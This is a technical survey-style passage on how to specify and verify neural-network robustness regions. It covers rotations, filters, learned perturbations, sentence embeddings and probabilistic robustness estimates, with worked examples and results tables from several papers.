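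Rotation is not resolvable either. Rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the grid, so software computes each new value by interpolation, meaning that it mixes the values of neighbouring pixels. Turning a picture by 15° twice therefore gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30° once. Li and colleagues handle this interpolation error by covering the curve of rotated pictures with small norm balls:

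1. Rotate the picture to many sample angles within the permitted range.
2. At each sample angle, use ordinary pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 ball around the rotated picture.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how fast the picture can change as the angle changes.
4. Check that every angle between two samples gives a picture inside one of the certified balls.

Suppose each ball has a radius of 0.3 and rotating the picture moves it by an ℓ2 distance of at most 2 per degree. Each ball then covers 0.15° on either side of its sample, so about 200 samples cover every rotation from −30° to 30°.

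On ImageNet, this method certified the correct label under all rotations within 30° for 30.4% of test images. Li and colleagues believed it was the first method to achieve useful certified accuracy against such transformations on a data set that large.

The guarantee covers only the transformation in the formula. When a camera tilts, new scenery enters the corners of the picture, but software that rotates a stored picture has to fill the corners with something else. The camera may also move closer, blur the scene or catch the sun. Li and colleagues can certify combinations of blur, brightness, contrast and sideways shifts, but somebody has to think of each change and write a formula for it.

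### Putting the change inside the network

A tester who already has a verifier can add the transformation to the network as extra layers. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called VeriS that does this. The new layers take a number z between 0 and 1, which sets the strength of the change, and output the changed input. The original network then classifies it. The verifier has to prove that the combined network, whose only input is z, gives the same label for every z from 0 to 1.

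For a filter, such as an echo or a blur, the extra layer computes

x + z · (filtered x − x).

In one example, an echo filter turns the signal [1, 2, 3, 4] into [1, 2.5, 4, 3]. At half strength, the output is [1, 2.25, 3.5, 3.5]. All possible outputs lie on the straight line between the original signal and the fully filtered one.

The smallest box around that line lets the third and fourth numbers each vary from 3 to 4, so it contains [1, 2, 4, 4]. The filter can't produce this signal at any strength, because a 4 in third place requires the full filter and a 4 in last place requires none. If the network fails on that signal, a verifier that uses the box reports a false counterexample.

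Duong and colleagues compared the two approaches on 3,564 filter problems. With the boxes, the verifier proved none and found counterexamples for all but 18. The researchers consider those counterexamples spurious because they break the links between the numbers. With the extra layer, the verifier proved 2,582 and found 760 genuine counterexamples. The comparison may understate how well boxes can perform, since Duong and colleagues built the boxes themselves and acknowledge that tighter ones may exist.

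The table shows the results with the extra layer as the permitted strength grows. Each cell gives the number of problems proved, refuted and left unanswered.

| Filter strength | Images, motion blur | Heart recordings, three filters | Spoken words, three filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | 523 / 17 / 0 | 248 / 5 / 35 | 360 / 0 / 0 |
| up to 50% | 374 / 145 / 21 | 153 / 79 / 56 | 349 / 1 / 10 |
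| up to 100% | 202 / 294 / 44 | 77 / 174 / 37 | 296 / 45 / 19 |

The heart-rhythm networks were much more fragile than the speech networks. With the filter at full strength, the verifier refuted 60% of the heart problems and 12.5% of the speech problems. Duong and colleagues suggest that filtering removes essential features from heart recordings but leaves speech understandable. If so, some of the changed predictions for heart recordings may not be mistakes, because a heavily filtered recording may no longer show the original rhythm.

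A single input also makes it practical to split the input range, and αβ-CROWN did much better splitting the range of z than splitting hidden units.

VeriS also handles time-warping, which speeds up some parts of a recording and slows down others. This change is harder to encode because each output mixes neighbouring samples in proportions that depend on z. The formula for these proportions contains absolute values, which verifiers bound poorly. Duong and colleagues replaced each |x| with the equivalent ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and merged some of the layers. With both modifications, the verifier solved 947 of the 1,944 time-warping problems, up from none.

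VeriS proved robustness in 947 of the warp problems and found no counterexamples. Duong and colleagues take the absence of counterexamples as a sign that the warps preserve the structure of the signals, but VeriS left the other 997 problems unresolved. For speech at the strongest warp, it proved robustness in only 19 of 360 problems. According to the paper's abstract, VeriS "verifies 78%" of the 5,508 problems across all the experiments, but this figure includes counterexamples, and it proved robustness in only 64%.

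The main weakness of this approach is that the region is thin, so a proof for horizontal motion blur does not cover blur at a slight angle. Intermediate strengths can also be unrealistic. At z = 0.5, the layer blends the sharp photograph with the blurred one, which leaves a faint sharp outline over a smear. A camera that moves half as far produces a shorter smear instead. Adding variables would allow more patterns, but Duong and colleagues warn that it could break constraints within the filter, such as the requirement that weights sum to 1, and so bring back spurious counterexamples.

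### Regions learned from examples

Rain, dusk and snow have no short formula. A tester can instead train a generative model, a network that produces pictures, on pairs that show a scene before and after the change. The model learns to turn an original picture x and a short list of numbers z into a changed picture g(x, z), and the region is

{ g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

Wong and Kolter proposed learned perturbation sets of this kind in 2020. Wu and colleagues later joined such a model to a classifier so that a verifier could analyse the two as one network, much as VeriS does with a filter. The region is again a norm ball, but it limits z instead of the pixels. If training has gone well, a small change in z makes the rain heavier or the light dimmer.

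A proof over this region covers the pictures that the model can generate, which may differ from how real weather looks. If all the training pairs show drizzle, a downpour probably lies outside the region. The region can also include pictures that it should not, which is more dangerous. For example, a model that smears small objects may erase a pedestrian from a street, and the constancy test then requires the classifier to report a pedestrian who is not in the picture.

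The tester can check for the first error with pairs that the model did not see in training. For each pair, the tester searches for the z that brings g(x, z) closest to the real changed picture. If the closest match is at an ℓ2 distance of 2 from the real picture, that picture is outside the region and the proof does not apply to it. To check for the second error, people must look at generated pictures, and they can check only a sample.

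Labelled data can also define the region without a generative model. DeepSafe (Gopinath et al., 2017) divides the data into groups of nearby points that share a label. A verifier checks whether the network gives that label throughout a region around the centre of each group. The data determine where each region lies and how large it is, so the tester doesn't have to pick one ε for all inputs.

This method assumes that the space between points with the same label also has that label. But that space may contain a picture of another class that is missing from the data set, which is also a problem for class separation.

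Regions drawn around groups can also be too large to verify. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tested a similar method on sentences, each converted into a list of 30 numbers. They divided the sentences of one class into 50 to 250 groups and drew a box around each group. On an ordinarily trained network, the verifier ERAN verified at most 4.08% of the boxes in any of these tests.

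### Sentences are isolated points

Casadio and colleagues studied two small classifiers that could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which proposed laws would require chatbots to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot might have to decline.

A network takes numbers as input, so an embedding function first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. This list is a point in the embedding space, where sentences with similar meanings are ideally close together. The tester can draw a norm ball around the point, as with a photograph.

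Every point in a ball around a photograph is a picture, even if it is an odd one, but most points in the embedding space for text do not correspond to any sentence. Changing one letter of a sentence moves it to another isolated point, which may be outside the ball. A proof can therefore cover infinitely many points but only one sentence, the one the tester started with. The tester also cannot inspect the region by turning its points back into sentences, because the embedding function has no inverse. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They also use the term for the possibility that the function places sentences with different meanings close together.

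They propose reporting three measures together:

- Verifiability is the share of regions in which a verifier can prove that the network gives every point the intended label.
- Generalisability is the share of new, reworded sentences whose points fall inside at least one region.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of another class.

Most verification papers report verifiability but not generalisability. A tester can raise verifiability to nearly 100% by making the regions tiny, but the regions may then contain no sentences that anyone would type. Larger regions generalise better because they capture more rewordings, but they are harder to verify.

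### Boxes around reworded sentences

Casadio and colleagues changed the shape of the region to improve the trade-off. They reworded each sentence several times, embedded all the versions and enclosed the embeddings in a hyper-rectangle, a box whose sides can have different lengths. An ℓ∞ ball, which they call an ε-cube, is the special case in which all sides have length 2ε.

Suppose, in two dimensions, the original sentence lies at (0.20, 0.50) and two rewordings lie at (0.30, 0.50) and (0.25, 0.52). The smallest hyper-rectangle containing all three measures 0.10 by 0.02, an area of 0.002. A cube centred on the original needs ε = 0.1 to include both rewordings, so it measures 0.2 by 0.2, an area of 0.04, which is 20 times as large. With 30 dimensions, the difference can be far greater. Casadio and colleagues also rotated the data before drawing the hyper-rectangles, so that the sides line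 up with the directions in which the sentences vary most.

The rewordings came from typing errors, from changed, repeated or deleted words, and, for medical questions, from a rewriting model called Polyjuice. The table compares the regions for an ordinarily trained network, with ERAN as the verifier. The reworded boxes use word changes for the robot questions and Polyjuice for the medical ones.

| Region | Robot questions: verifiability | Robot questions: generalisability | Medical questions: verifiability | Medical questions: generalisability |
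|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

A region can be verifiable yet contain few of the changes that occur in the world. ERAN proved that the prediction stays constant in almost all of the 989 smallest cubes around medical questions, but together these cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings.

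Comparing the larger cubes with the reworded boxes shows the effect of shape. For medical questions, the two captured about the same share of rewordings, but ERAN proved that the prediction stays constant in ten times as many boxes as cubes. The boxes' average volume was about 200 times that of the cubes, so smaller size does not explain the difference, though a few very large boxes may account for much of that average.

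Part of the boxes' advantage came from using ERAN, an incomplete verifier. With Marabou, a complete verifier, the results for medical questions were 61.57% for the boxes and 37.96% for the cubes, a much smaller gap than with ERAN. For robot questions, they were 11.69% and 1.79%.

The generalisability figures also overstate how useful the boxes are. The test included the kinds of rewording used to shape the boxes, so the boxes should capture more of these than of the rewordings real users would type. Also, the 47.67% for robot questions counts sentences in all 3,400 boxes, but even Marabou proved fewer than one in eight of those boxes, and a sentence in an unproven box has no guarantee.

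Casadio and colleagues also trained networks on the worst points they could find inside the boxes. This raised the share of medical boxes that Marabou could verify from 61.57% to 82.24%. Adding the reworded sentences to the training data instead lowered the share to 38.22%. The added sentences train the network only at isolated points, but a proof must also cover the space between them.

A more precise shape can help further, if the verifier supports it. A zonotope has parallel opposite faces that can lean in several directions, so it can fit the points more closely than a box. With the verifier CORA, changing from boxes to zonotopes raised the share proved from 29.10% to 55.73% on the medical network trained with Polyjuice rewordings. Using a stronger verifier made more difference than changing the shape, as αβ-CROWN proved 88.41% with boxes, the only shape it accepts in this comparison.

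### Do the boxes contain only the right sentences?

In a second set of experiments, the researchers added rewordings by Vicuna, a language model, and counted the sentences inside verified boxes. They also discarded rewordings whose embeddings pointed in a very different direction from the original's. These were the best results for each data set:

| Measure | Robot questions | Medical questions |
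|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 21.89% | 73.47% |
| Generalisability | 21.65% (9,530 of 44,013) | 70.6% (10,964 of 15,530) |
| Embedding error | 0.09% (3 of 3,400) | 0% (0 of 989) |

These figures better show how useful a proof could be to a chatbot's designer. About seven in ten reworded medical questions fell inside a verified box, so the network was guaranteed to classify them correctly. The proportion for the robot questions was about two in ten. The network may also classify the remaining questions correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

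The low embedding error is encouraging, but it comes from checking the boxes against a limited set of reworded sentences from the other class, about 40,000 for the robot questions and 13,000 for the medical ones. Other sentences could still fall inside. One box for robot questions contained "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?", and the classifier provably treats that insult as a question about whether the chatbot is human. This mistake is harmless in a screening filter, because the chatbot would only disclose that it is a machine when nobody had asked. In a filter that certifies messages as safe, the same mistake could let a dangerous message through.

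Rewording can also change a message's meaning so that its original label no longer applies. For example, Vicuna reworded a message asking whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Two people checked a sample of 290 rewordings. For Vicuna's versions of the robot-data sentences, one judged that the original label still applied in 78% of cases and the other in 70%. They often disagreed about which rewordings kept the label, partly because it is unclear which questions call for disclosure.

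If a faulty rewording that changes a sentence's class is used to define a box, the box contains a sentence of another class. The embedding error does not reveal this, because the test treats every rewording as having its original label. The faulty rewording even raises generalisability, since it counts as correctly captured.

The embedding model also affects the region. When Casadio and colleagues replaced it with a larger one, the best verifiability for medical questions fell from 73.47% to 24.92%. They made the boxes the same way, but the new model placed the sentences farther apart, which made the boxes far larger. Reporting only the kinds of rewording therefore doesn't fully specify the region.

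### Inputs with different units

Hyper-rectangles are also useful when the inputs are physical measurements, because they allow a different error range for each input. An ε-cube allows the same error in every input, which makes sense for pixels because they all share the same brightness scale. An aircraft controller, however, may receive a distance in feet and an angle in radians. An error of 0.1 feet in the distance is negligible, but an error of 0.1 radians in the angle is almost six degrees.

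Engineers usually rescale the inputs to a common range, but this only partly solves the problem. Suppose distances run from 0 to 60,000 feet and angles cover a full circle. An ε of 1% of each range then allows errors of 600 feet and 3.6 degrees, and there is no reason to expect the two sensors' errors to be in that proportion.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) argues for giving each input variable its own lower and upper limit. An engineer can take each limit from the specification of the sensor that measures that variable. The limits can also define a region that isn't built around a particular data point, such as every situation in which another aircraft is within a certain distance and approaching from a certain range of angles. The standard safety requirements for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have this form.

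This flexibility adds little work to verification, because the tools already accept separate minimum and maximum values for each input. If an input should not change, the two values can be equal, as in the discrimination test described by Reshef and colleagues.

A hyper-rectangle still treats the inputs as independent, so it includes every combination of the sensors' largest errors. But real errors may have a common cause. If one faulty clock makes a radar overestimate both distance and speed, the readings that can occur lie in a thin diagonal strip of the hyper-rectangle. A verifier may then find a counterexample that this fault could never produce, in a corner where the distance is too high and the speed is too low.

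## What changes when perturbations are described by a probability distribution?

When testers use a hyper-rectangle, they treat all sensor readings inside it the same, including those in a corner that the sensors almost never reach. A perturbation distribution can give that corner a very low probability. The tester then measures how often the prediction changes, rather than whether it ever changes.

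For a network f, a data point x and a radius ε, the probabilistic robustness is

PR(x, ε) = P( f(x + δ) = f(x) ),

where the perturbation δ comes from the chosen distribution, limited to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Zhao reads this as a proportion. If the tester kept drawing perturbations forever, PR is the share that would leave the prediction unchanged, and 1 − PR is the failure rate. In the earlier example with 17 equally likely brightness shifts, two of which change the label, PR is 15/17, or about 88%.

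A PR of 1 is slightly weaker than a certificate. A continuous distribution gives every point a probability of zero, so an isolated adversarial example can exist without lowering PR.

The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε means that the tester still has to choose a radius. In Zhao's table of methods for estimating probabilistic robustness and related measures, 12 of the 15 entries use noise measured by a norm. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019), an early case for the probabilistic view, argues that when nobody is attacking, the inputs near x are not all equally likely, and a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable. But its definition draws pairs from the distribution of inputs the network receives in use and considers only pairs within a fixed distance of each other. With MNIST digits, few pairs would qualify at the usual radii, because no test image has a neighbour within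 0.33.

### Why random noise rarely finds the worst direction

A linear classifier shows how far the two kinds of test can disagree. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is +1 or −1. It predicts class A when its margin, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, is positive. At the data point, the margin is 3.

An attacker lowers each input with a weight of +1 by ε and raises each input with a weight of −1 by ε. This reduces the margin by ε per input, or 3,072ε in total. The prediction flips once ε exceeds 3/3,072, which is about a quarter of one brightness step (1/255).

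Now suppose each input instead receives independent noise, spread evenly between −8/255 and +8/255. The noise can be 32 times as large as the change the attacker needed, but it rarely flips the prediction:

1. Noise spread evenly between −ε and +ε has a standard deviation of ε/√3, which here is 0.0181.
2. For independent changes, the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of their number. The margin therefore has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.0181, or about 1.004.
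3. The noise flips the prediction only if it lowers the margin by more than 3, which is 2.99 standard deviations.
4. A sum of so many independent changes closely follows the normal curve, so this happens with a probability of about 0.0014, or once in about 700 tries.

The gap exists because the random changes mostly cancel out. About half push the margin up and half push it down, whereas the attacker's changes all push it the same way. At the same ε, the attacker can move the margin by 96 times the standard deviation of the change caused by noise.

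The changes cancel only if they are independent. If all the weights are +1 and the noise shifts the whole picture's brightness by a single random amount between −8/255 and +8/255, each input has the same range and probabilities as before. But the changes now add up, and the prediction flips about 48% of the time. A distribution therefore has to describe how the inputs vary together, as well as how much each one varies.

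The radius also still matters a great deal, as the same classifier shows under independent noise:

| ε | Largest possible fall in the margin | Standard deviation of the margin | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 48.2 | 0.50 | about 1 in a billion |
| 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.00 | 0.0014 |
| 16/255 | 192.8 | 2.01 | 0.068 |

In 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball almost always lies near the surface, so the exact radius still matters even though the ball also contains smaller perturbations. Shrinking the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by 0.99 to the power 3,072, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Nearly all of the volume therefore lies within 1% of the surface, and a tester would have to draw about 26 trillion perturbations to expect one from deeper inside.

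In an ℓ∞ ball, a perturbation is near the surface if even one of its 3,072 numbers is near the limit, so being near the surface doesn't make it extreme. In a typical sample, about 31 numbers are within 1% of the limit, and the average change is half the limit. The attacker's perturbation has every number at the limit, which puts it in a corner of the ball that random sampling will almost never reach.

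Normal noise also concentrates near a single ℓ2 length, so a tester who wants the result to reflect small perturbations has to draw each perturbation's size first and then its direction.

### How many samples does a small failure rate need?

The simplest way to estimate PR is plain sampling, which means drawing perturbations, running the network on each and counting the failures. This requires no access to the network's weights, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs.

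It does depend on how small a failure rate the tester wants to establish. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent samples is (1 − p)^N. To support the claim that the rate is below p at 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires about 3/p samples without a failure:

- For a failure rate below 0.001, the tester needs about 3,000.
- For a failure rate below 0.000001, the tester needs about 3 million.

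The linear classifier would usually fail the first of these tests. At a failure rate of 0.0014, 3,000 samples contain about four failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 1.5%.

The 95% confidence level is how often the sampling procedure avoids a wrong conclusion. It is separate from the failure rate, which describes the network under the chosen distribution. If a tester applies the procedure to 100 inputs whose failure rates are all just above the limit, about five will pass by chance.

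Measuring a rate takes more samples than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating a rate p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p samples, or 100 million for a rate of one in a million. Each sample requires a full run of the network, and the tester has to repeat the procedure for every data point.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduced this cost for rare failures with multi-level splitting, a technique that dates from studies of particle transmission around 1950. It replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. For the linear classifier, it would work roughly like this:

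1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and calculate the margin for each. The lowest tenth have margins below 1.71.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Then move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would leave the ball or lift the margin above 1.71. The copies spread out over the perturbations in that lowest tenth.
3. The lowest tenth of the new set have margins below 0.66. Repeat the copying and moving with this lower limit.
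4. About 14% of the resulting set have negative margins, so they are adversarial examples.
5. Multiply the shares. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.0014.

Plain sampling takes fewer runs of the network than splitting when failures are this common. It could measure a rate of 0.0014 to within 10% in about 71,000 runs, while each round of moves in splitting takes 10 million with the settings that Webb and colleagues used (1,000 steps for each of 10,000 copies). But for a rate of one in a trillion, splitting takes a little over 100 million runs and plain sampling takes 100 trillion.

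If the network has no adversarial examples in the ball, the margin limit never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the estimated failure rate falls below a threshold, and report the rate as zero. In one experiment they set this threshold at about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

One test of the method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network and found counterexamples to 172. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172 and found none for the other 328. Plain sampling, with 10 billion samples per property, missed the counterexamples to eight of the properties where they were rarest. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and about three minutes with plain sampling.

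The two methods also agreed on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. For rarer failures, nobody has an independent figure for comparison. The estimate is unbiased only if the moving copies explore the whole permitted set, and Webb and colleagues found that rarer failures and larger images needed more steps, so a tester should increase the number of steps until the estimate stops changing.

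In an experiment relevant to the choice of radius, they further trained an MNIST network to withstand perturbations of up to 0.1 and measured its failure rate at several radii during the training. The extra training improved robustness at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.3 robustness began to fall after about 20 rounds, a decline that testing only at 0.2 would have missed.

### Bounds calculated from the network

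Sampling always leaves some chance that the sample was unrepresentative. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by calculating a limit on the failure rate from the network's weights. It starts with the linear bounds that ordinary verifiers use, which guarantee that within the ball, the network's margin is never lower than some linear formula A·x + d. The network can therefore fail only when that formula is zero or negative. Because the formula is linear, its distribution under random noise is easy to analyse.

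For independent noise that is symmetric around zero and never larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent terms can stray from its average, gives

failure rate ≤ exp( −m² / (2ε²‖A‖²) ),

where m is the value of the linear formula at the data point, which must be positive, and ‖A‖ is the ℓ2 length of its list of weights.

In the linear example, m = 3 and ‖A‖² = 3,072. At ε = 8/255, the inequality limits the failure rate to 23%, far above the true 0.14%. It is loose because it allows for any symmetric noise within the range, including noise that always moves each input by the full ε. It still guarantees a failure rate of at most 0.01% for ε up to 3.2/255, about 13 times the radius at which an attacker succeeds.

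The gains on real networks were much smaller. Weng and colleagues compared the largest radius that a worst-case method could certify with the largest at which at least 99.99% of perturbations were provably safe. These are averages over ten images, for networks with 1,024 units per layer:

| Network | Worst case | 99.99% safe | 5% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 |
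| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

The last column shows why. On the CIFAR-10 network, relaxing the requirement from 99.99% to a nearly useless 5% increases the radius by only 0.00001. Linear bounds get looser as the ball grows, and just beyond a radius of 0.0021 the formula is negative even at the original image, so no assumption about the noise can help. PROVEN replaces the worst-case perturbation with a random one but keeps the worst-case approximation of the network, which is the main limit on the radius in deep networks.

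The 99.99% is the share of perturbations that are safe, although the paper calls it a "confidence". The bound itself is certain if the noise has the assumed distribution.

Weng and colleagues' results for normal noise are less secure. They choose a standard deviation of at most a third of ε, but the earlier camera example showed that three standard deviations are too few to reliably keep the noise in every pixel within ε. If the standard deviation is exactly a third of ε and the noise is independent across pixels, about 88% of noisy MNIST images fall outside the ball, where the linear formula may not be a valid bound.

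### Sampling rotations, blur and colour

A tester can also sample semantic perturbations by drawing a random angle or amount of blur and applying it to the image. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, certify an image if at most 5% of such changes could alter the prediction. They run the network on the transformed images, so they don't need a bound on interpolation error or a formula that a verifier can handle.

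PRoA decides how many samples to draw as it goes. After each batch, it calculates the share of safe samples and a margin of error, and it stops once the whole range within that margin lies above or below 95%. An ordinary confidence interval would give too many false results here, because each repeated check is another opportunity to get a favourable answer by chance. PRoA therefore uses a wider margin that stays valid whenever the tester stops.

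That safety requires many samples. At 99.99% confidence, an image with no failures needs about 3,800 samples to pass, while the simple calculation for failure-free samples gives 180. The difference is mostly because PRoA's margin of error, like Hoeffding's inequality, does not shrink when failures are rare. An image with frequent failures needs fewer samples because the answer is soon clear.

The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training on 1,000 images, with PRoA at 99.99% confidence. The last column counts the images the network classified correctly at every point on a grid of possible changes.

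| Change | Accuracy under random changes | Certified by PRoA | Correct at every grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 35° | 76.8% | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| Shift up to 30% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 62.8% |
| Resizing up to 30% | 86.9% | 67.1% | 45.4% |
| Brightness and contrast up to 30% | 92.7% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 18.1% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Under rotation, the network is right about three quarters of the time on average, but PRoA certifies only a third of the images. Many images, not just a few, must therefore fail at a substantial share of angles, which can't be seen from the average alone.

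PRoA's figures may also be too low, because it counts a sample as safe only if no class probability changes by more than half the gap between the top two probabilities. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.3, so the limit is 0.15. If a small rotation raises "dog" to 0.8, PRoA counts the rotated image as a failure, although the network has become more certain of the same label.

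Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend also tested a network trained against attacks within an ℓ2 ball. PRoA certified this network on 35.7% of images under brightness and contrast changes, compared with 84.1% for the ordinary network, and on 15.4% under rotation, compared with 32.0%. Its lower accuracy on unaltered images, 83.9%, explains only part of these gaps. It did better under blur, with 18.8% certified compared with 3.4%. Robustness to one set of perturbations was therefore a poor predictor of robustness to another. Sampling made this comparison possible on networks of ordinary size. PRoA also worked on four large ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer, taking roughly 4 to 71 seconds per image.

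### Between the average and the worst case

An average failure rate of 1% over a whole data set doesn't show whether every image fails under 1% of perturbations or one image in a hundred fails under all of them. A worst-case test doesn't measure how often each image fails, so it treats an image that fails under one perturbation in a billion the same as one that always fails.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale between these extremes. They calculate

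( average over δ of loss(x + δ)^q )^(1/q),

where q is at least 1. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and the result approaches the worst loss in the region, apart from losses on sets of perturbations with zero probability.

For the linear classifier, with a loss of 1 when the prediction flips and 0 otherwise, the measure is 0.0014 at q = 1, 0.037 at q = 2, 0.52 at q = 10 and 0.94 at q = 100. It moves smoothly from the average to the worst case, but a value of 0.52 does not correspond to any rate that an engineer could compare with a safety requirement. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* and add that the measure is hard to compute during training.

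They propose ignoring a fixed fraction ρ of the perturbations instead. A network is robust at x, whose true label is y, if

P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) ≤ ρ.

With ρ = 0.01, the network may mislabel up to 1% of the perturbed inputs and still pass. The linear classifier passes at ε = 8/255 because its failure rate is 0.0014, but it would fail with ρ = 0.001. The score for a data set is the share of inputs that pass. An image that always fails therefore counts as only one failure, but low failure rates on other images can't offset it. PRoA's certificates have the same structure, with ρ = 0.05 and a statistical margin of error.

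For losses that take values other than 0 and 1, Robey and colleagues use the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a share ρ of perturbations. If ρ is 0.01, this is the 99th percentile of the loss. Training on a percentile is difficult, so they train on a related measure from finance, conditional value at risk, which averages the loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations.

They expect this relaxation to preserve more accuracy, because a few rare perturbations may account for most of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. In the high-dimensional settings they analyse, a classifier can satisfy the relaxed definition and still be as accurate on unperturbed data as the best possible classifier, but one that satisfies the worst-case definition cannot. On CIFAR-10, their training method also beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points when the test required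 correct labels on 99% of the points in ℓ∞ balls. According to Zhao, however, such methods do little to improve robustness against attacks.

In high dimensions, even a small ρ means disregarding an enormous number of inputs. For a full CIFAR-10 ball of radius 8/255, the number of images in one per cent of the ball has 3,778 digits. Disregarding that many is harmless if the perturbations really are random, but it gives an attacker many inputs to choose from.

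Zhao noted in 2025 that the field had no benchmark for probabilistic robustness. Papers use different distributions, radii and tolerated failure rates, so their scores are rarely comparable.

### Estimating robustness while a language model runs

The tests described so far take place before anyone uses the network. Because sampling needs only the network's outputs, a tester can also apply it to each new input as it arrives. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) adapts RoMA, an earlier sampling method for images, to language models that classify text. A later version of the paper, *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2026), proposes using the adapted method to monitor models in use.

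For each sentence, the method works as follows:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with words that lie close to them in an embedding space, and produce up to 1,000 reworded sentences.
2. Run the model on each one and record its confidence in the second most likely label.
3. Check whether these confidence scores follow a normal curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation that may bring them closer to one.
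4. Use the distribution of scores to estimate how often the second label would win.

Assuming a normal curve lets the method estimate the rate of failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. In the linear example, 1,000 samples would contain only one or two failures, but the full sample would be enough to estimate the margin's average and spread quite accurately, and those two numbers give the failure rate of 0.0014. If the scores do not follow the normal curve, the estimated rate can be badly wrong.

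Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on 1,821 sentences expressing a positive or negative opinion. The scores followed a normal curve for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. On average, about 97% of the rewordings kept the right label.

They also replaced single letters to imitate typing errors, but the resulting scores did not follow a normal curve even after the transformation. A sample of 500 sentences gave robustness of 94.44% and 93.94% for the two versions, and checking every possible replacement gave 94.61% and 93.84%. These results agree well, but they are averages over many sentences, which are much easier to estimate than a rare failure on one sentence.

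A better estimate doesn't solve the problem of rewordings that reverse the true label. Such rewordings can easily occur here because words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often lie close together in an embedding space.

To check RoMA's accuracy, Levy and colleagues compared it with an exact method that divides a small network's input space into safe and unsafe parts and measures their volumes. The exact method finished on six networks, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact results on each. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI regulation, cites this result as confirmation that sampling can meet the needs of mission-critical systems.

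The comparison supports a weaker claim because the six networks failed on between 10.6% and 95.35% of inputs, while a critical system might need a failure rate below one in a million. An error of one percentage point is small when the rate is 50%, but it is ten thousand times as large as a rate of one in a million. Failures were rarer on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but the exact method ran out of time there after 24 hours, so no comparison was possible.

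Speed also limits its use as a monitor. The word-replacement test took under 36 minutes for all 1,821 sentences, or about 1.2 seconds each on one graphics processor. The typing-error test took up to 11 hours, or about 22 seconds each. Such delays might be acceptable for a small classifier that screens messages. Running a large chatbot up to 1,000 extra times per message would multiply the computation needed for every answer, unless the operator used far fewer samples or checked only some messages.

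A monitor has no true label for a new message, so it can detect unstable predictions but not wrong predictions that are stable. A low estimated probability that the prediction stays constant is a reason to have a person review the message. If an attacker has already altered the message, the monitor samples around the altered version, where the wrong prediction may be stable.

Free-text answers need a different comparison because they have no single label that should stay constant. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar, 2025) presents a test of whether a perturbation changes a model's responses. The test reports the size of the change and a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the perturbation had no effect. The size matters because even a trivial difference in wording becomes statistically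 significant with enough samples. The test is designed for audits, where an auditor can collect many responses to the same question.

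## What if nobody knows the distribution?

A tester who describes perturbations by a distribution instead of drawing a boundary still faces a hard choice, because they must decide how much each perturbation counts. This can matter just as much as deciding which perturbations to include. In the linear example, the failure rate rose from 0.14% to 48% when the noise moved all the inputs together instead of independently.

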